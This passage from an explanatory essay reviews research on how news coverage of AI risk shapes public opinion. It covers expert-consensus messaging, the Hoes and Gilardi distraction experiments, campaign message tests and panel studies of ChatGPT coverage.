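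Correcting people's idea of what experts think may not change their own opinions. *The "Gateway Belief" illusion* cites studies in which messages about the climate consensus did not change people's beliefs about climate change or their support for climate policies. By contrast, *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which misinformation lowered people's estimates of the consensus, and with them their belief in human-caused warming and their support for action. Reporters don't have to settle this, because telling readers accurately what experts think is worthwhile even if it doesn't change readers' own views.

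### A sentence for AI

None of those experiments was about AI. To apply the remedy, a reporter would need a sentence that gives the spread of expert opinion as well as its middle. Using the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, it might read:

In a 2023 survey, half of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something comparable at 5% or less, while at least 38% put it at 10% or more. The response rate was 15%.

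That sentence takes 39 words, while a climate reporter can summarize expert opinion with "97% of climate scientists agree". One percentage is enough for climate because the question is yes-or-no. The AI sentence has to describe a distribution, so an anxious reader will notice the 38% and a relaxed one the 5%.

It also answers only one of the disputed questions. A story about the Hugging Face break-in would need a different sentence, about how hard it is to make models do what their developers intend, and no survey figure on that is as well known as the 5%. The figures are also three years old, and the models have changed a great deal since.

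The more basic problem is that the 97% summarises conclusions scientists reached by testing, while the 5% summarises guesses, many by people who had hardly thought about the subject. The sentence conveys only the weight of opinion, so a careful reporter would add evidence, such as what outside investigators found when they examined a real incident.

Dissenters are also harder to discount on AI than on climate, because many of them on both sides are leading researchers. In a 2025 experiment (*The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*), people read a scientist's claim and an objection to it. They believed the claim a little less when the objector had relevant expertise (an average rating of 5.94 against 6.24, d = 0.14). Whether the objector had a vested interest made no significant difference. Disclosing who pays a source is still fair to readers, but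 if this result holds for AI, disclosure may not change how much they believe the source.

Koehler's economics study suggests that balanced reporting on AI would do most harm on questions where most researchers lean one way, such as whether technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks at all. More than three quarters of the people in Field's survey said they should. Where experts are split, as they are over the probability of extinction, quoting one from each side should hardly distort readers' sense of how much experts agree, though it could still hide the typical estimate if the two say 99% and zero.

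### Extinction headlines and present harms

Critics of the press, including the Intercept and Fox News, have complained that talk of extinction diverts attention from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They ran the first on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

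Each participant read five headlines with their opening lines, except those in the control group, who read none. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

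Participants then rated how far AI could cause each kind of outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised after the first study that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be. So they asked about likelihood and severity separately in the second study, and used all three questions in the third. The table shows how much the extinction headlines raised or lowered each rating.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
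|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause an existential catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Immediate harms are likely within ten years | 1–10 | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact | 1–10 | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

\* Not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction. In the first study they also made people slightly more worried about immediate harms, the opposite of what the critics predict. Only the −0.42 in the second study favours the critics, and it narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). The larger third study did not reproduce it. That study's reported figures imply a margin of error from about −0.2 to +0.4, so it could have missed a small distraction effect but probably not one as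 large as the second study's.

People in every group of the third study thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing the immediate harms. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Hoes concludes in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce attention to present ones.

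The experiments have limits that matter for journalism. People read five headlines once and answered immediately, while critics worry about the effects of months of coverage. Rewriting the headlines in one sober style also removed much of the drama that critics object to, and a phrase like NBC's "Doomsday warning!" would have been cut. The ratings also didn't make people choose between risks, since someone could give both extinction and discrimination a 9.

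### Distraction higher up

The critics' best reply is that the distraction argument was mainly about funders and legislators, not the public. Hoes and Gilardi themselves trace the idea to a worry that misguided fears would divert resources. Funders have fixed budgets and legislators have limited time, so they have to choose between priorities in a way that survey respondents don't. According to *Big bang, low bar*, by the autumn of 2023 people had discussed existential risk from AI in the White House, in 10 Downing Street and from the president's lectern in the European Parliament. That year a Nature editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and act on actual risks. If officials did divert resources from those risks to existential risk, a survey of the public would not detect it.

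The reply is stronger because the public ranks AI low among political problems. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, cite research showing that officials, lobbyists and institutions mostly decide policy on issues that voters don't consider urgent. On such an issue, a newspaper may influence policy more by alarming one minister than by alarming many readers.

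But this version of the hypothesis needs its own evidence, such as a budget that shrank or a discrimination bill that was delayed. Swoboda and colleagues examined the argument about money and found no such evidence. Officials can also respond to one fear by funding work that helps with others. A government that hires experts to test models because it fears extinction can also have them check whether a model helps criminals break into banks. Hoes and Gilardi refuted the claim that extinction headlines make ordinary readers care less about present harms, at least in the short run, but they did not test the claim about governments and funders.

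### What people say would move them

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which warnings about AI would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth out of six.

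The test came from campaigners at the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and Blue State, who want the public to demand regulation of AI. They say early warnings of mortal danger moved them, so they had no obvious wish to find that such warnings fail. But the result supports their proposed strategy of winning people over to regulation by talking about everyday worries.

Forcing people to choose shows which message they prefer, not whether any message would get them to act. Someone who would sign none of the petitions still has to pick one. With only three messages per theme, one clumsy sentence can also lower a whole theme's score. The mental health theme scored badly largely because people disliked one line about an AI therapist. Without it, the theme's average was zero, the middle of the scale. The fieldwork took place almost a year before the risk of extinction from AI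 led the evening news, so the ranking may have changed.

AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* describes research from Munich and Vienna which found that believing AI destroys more jobs than it creates makes people less satisfied with democracy and less likely to take part in political debates about technology. Campaigners who frighten people about their jobs, their favourite theme, could therefore make them less willing to join the debate.

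### Ordinary reading

Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, studied people who chose their own news, whereas experiments make people read things they might have skipped. They surveyed a panel of Dutch adults several times, starting shortly after ChatGPT's launch, and asked how often they read each of 11 news outlets. They also used software to score the tone of 2,056 articles about ChatGPT that those outlets published between January and October 2023. They combined the survey answers with the article data to estimate how much coverage, and of what kind, each person had probably seen in the four weeks before each survey.

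Coverage taught people that ChatGPT existed. Among those who had not yet heard of it, a statistical model predicts that 54% of heavier readers of ChatGPT news would learn of it by the next survey, compared with 45% of lighter readers. But reading more of this news did not change whether people thought ChatGPT would make society better or worse, or how large an effect they expected. People became slightly more positive about ChatGPT over the year.

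That is evidence against the idea that readers simply adopt their opinions from newspapers, though the study could easily have missed a small effect. Its estimate of what each person saw is rough, and the tone of the coverage hardly changed during those ten months, so readers had little change to respond to. The survey asked about ChatGPT's effect on society, not about losing control of AI.

Opposite effects in different groups can also average out to no effect. In a representative survey of American adults, *In AI We Trust* (2025) found that the link between people's media diets and their trust in those who manage AI differed significantly between liberals and conservatives.

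Studies that don't measure what people read can overstate the influence of the press. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) surveyed people in Switzerland before and after ChatGPT appeared. Support for using AI fell and demand for human control rose, especially for medical decisions. The researchers think that stories about chatbots' errors and biases probably contributed, but they left analyzing that coverage to future work. People may just as easily have lost confidence by using the chatbots.

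The evidence from 2026 is thin and mostly predates September. In March, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined how exposure to AI in news and entertainment is associated with people's expectations of how the technology will develop, in *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence*. Exposure may shape those expectations, but people who expect superhuman machines soon may also seek out stories about them. Marketing-Interactive's *Public trust in AI rises as media becomes more sceptical, CARMA finds* reports figures from CARMA, a media intelligence firm, for the first half of the year. Coverage became more sceptical, while the share of people who trust AI rose from 26% in 2025 to 30%. CARMA polled 19 countries but sampled news from 45 markets, so the comparison is loose. If both trends are real, readers were not simply following the press.

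The largest recorded change in opinion came from a live event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an evening at Harvard where the audience heard a talk on existential risk and then a two-sided conversation. Their median estimate of the risk, if nothing impedes the development of advanced AI, rose from 50% to 70%. People had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and the researchers asked again only at the end of the event, so the results are weak evidence about the wider public or how long the change lasted. Still, the audience moved a long way in one direction despite hearing two sides, and those who knew least about the subject beforehand moved furthest.
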